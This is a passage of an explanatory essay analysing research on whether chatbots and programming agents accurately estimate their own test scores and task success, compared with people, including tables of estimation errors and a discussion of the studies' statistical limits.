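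The main text doesn't report any group's average confidence in single answers, so the confidence-frequency gap can't be calculated from it. It shows only that the gap was at least 6 points for people on the trivia test, who estimated afterwards that they had got 44% right, when the lowest confidence they could give in an answer was 50%. Their estimate may have been below chance because they neglected lucky guesses. For the chatbots, the confidence scale allows a gap in either direction. A supplement gives the average confidence for each question, and a breakdown by chatbot would be enough to calculate each one's gap. Without that calculation, the studies show how accurate the estimated totals were, but not whether averaging the confidences would have been more accurate.

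### Do chatbots learn from taking the test?

Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from taking a test, whereas chatbots mostly don't. People can notice how hard it was to remember something or how quickly an answer came to mind. Psychologists call these *mnemonic cues*, and the researchers think chatbots lack them. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast episode about the paper, Daniel Oppenheimer based this view on the before-and-after results. He also said that the researchers might not fully agree on whether people and chatbots use the same processes.

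The results are more mixed than Bittel suggests in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for the researchers' university, where he says that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations. The table shows how many questions the estimates were off by, on average, before and after each test.

| Average miss | Drawings | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
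| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

People's estimates clearly improved after the test only in the drawing game. Their improvement on the university questions was borderline significant, and they didn't improve on trivia. Haiku improved on both of its tests, and the researchers say it deserves further study.

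A more accurate estimate after the test is also weak evidence of learning. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question on both tests. This made it more accurate on trivia, where its first estimate was too low, but less accurate on the university questions. People lowered their estimates by a little over one question on both tests, which helped on the university questions, where they had started too high. A participant who always moved their estimate in the same direction, regardless of how the test went, could produce any of these results.

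Learning from the experience should also make the estimates follow the scores. A person or run that did unusually well should tend to give a higher estimate afterwards. The paper doesn't report this correlation, but it follows from other figures in the paper. If $s_S$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $s_E$ that of the estimates and $s_D$ that of the differences between them, the correlation is

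$$r = \frac{s_S^2 + s_E^2 - s_D^2}{2\, s_S\, s_E}.$$

The paper reports $s_S$ and $s_E$, and $s_D$ can be calculated from its t-tests. For Haiku's estimates after the trivia test, $s_S$ is 1.96, $s_E$ is 1.22 and $s_D$ is about 2.48, so the correlation $r$ is about −0.17. Across the four chatbots and both tests, the correlation after the test was between −0.17 and 0.11. With 100 runs, chance alone can produce correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2, so there is no sign that any chatbot's estimate depended on how well it had done in that run. Haiku's estimates became more accurate because they were lower in general.

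People's estimates were no better on these two tests. Their correlations with actual scores were about −0.07 on trivia and −0.20 on the university questions, which isn't surprising when most answers were guesses. In the drawing game, the correlation was about 0.30 beforehand and 0.37 afterwards. The rise may reflect some learning, but most of the reduction in people's average error came from giving less extreme estimates. Cash and colleagues reported in an earlier poster that the fall in people's average overestimation in that game wasn't significant.

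The studies therefore don't show that people learned much from taking the tests, so they can't show that chatbots lack something that helped people. The experiments on the internal workings of Gemma and two other models, described in the previous section, also found that the models assessed each answer as they produced it, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots get no cues from answering. Chatbots may have these cues but not use them well when estimating a total.

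The estimates may also have been higher simply because the chatbots added up their stated confidences, or did something similar. By the end of the test, the conversation contained a confidence for every answer. If GPT-4o's confidences on trivia averaged 78%, they would add up to 17.2 right answers, which was its estimate. Comparing the average confidence in each run with the estimate would show whether the chatbots were doing something like this.

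### A hundred runs of one chatbot

Cash and colleagues acknowledge that repeated conversations with one chatbot aren't independent the way different people are. GPT-4o's estimates after the trivia test had a standard deviation of only 0.66 questions, so nearly every run gave almost the same number. Treating 100 runs as 100 participants makes the results look more certain than they are.

More runs measure more precisely how a chatbot does on these 22 questions, but they add no new questions. If a chatbot gave the same answers every time, 100 runs would be no more informative than one, and the estimate of its accuracy on this kind of trivia would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The real chatbots' answers varied between runs, so the estimates of their accuracy are more certain than that, but only more questions could remove the remaining uncertainty.

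The finding that GPT-4o overestimates its scores is fairly secure, because it did so by 15 points or more on two separate sets of questions. The finding that Sonnet underestimates its scores is less secure. Sonnet's estimates were 9 points too low on trivia but only 1 point too low on the university questions, and a slightly different choice of trivia questions could have changed the trivia result a lot.

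### Programming agents estimating their chances

Newer studies have asked AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, how likely they are to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change several files of a real program. For each task, one copy of a model wrote the solution and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy could inspect the program's files but couldn't run code. It made its estimate before the work began, during the work or after seeing the finished solution.

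| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Average estimate before (%) | Average estimate after (%) | After looking for bugs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |

The least successful model again gave the highest estimates. But unlike most of the chatbots, two of the three models gave lower estimates after the work than before it. An important difference between the set-ups is that the second copy was reviewing a solution it hadn't just written.

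In the last column, the researchers told the second copy to find problems with the solution before estimating. This lowered every model's average estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about 11 points when the solution worked and 12 when it didn't, so the prompt made that model more cautious without helping it recognize bad solutions. The other two models' estimates fell more for failed solutions than for working ones, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

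A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overestimation. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own solutions an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

The estimates also changed as the work progressed. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read a partial record of the work, and its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. The estimates fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that Claude Sonnet models' estimates rose as they worked on 499 similar tasks. Those models estimated their own chances after each step, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy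 make the estimates and told it to consider signs of confusion. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* also tested what models learn from feedback, using a longer version of the chatbots' practice rounds. The researchers offered each model nine programming jobs, one at a time, each paying \$1 for success and costing \$1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. The model estimated its chance of success, decided whether to take the job, and learned the result only if it took the job. At the ninth job, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

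Some models became more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to take only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. Like Haiku on the trivia test, it improved by being more cautious overall. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its average profit stayed near zero.

Models can also be asked something more general, such as how skilled they are at a kind of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. The models' performance also varied a great deal between tasks that used the same data, so an accurate estimate for a subject could still be wrong for a particular task within it.

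The two programming studies averaged separate estimates for each task, so they extend the evidence on average confidence to newer models but don't test asking for a total. The researchers could easily add this test by telling an agent about the benchmark, showing it a few sample tasks and asking how many of the 100 it would complete. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate before starting was 99%, so its total is very unlikely to be less accurate.
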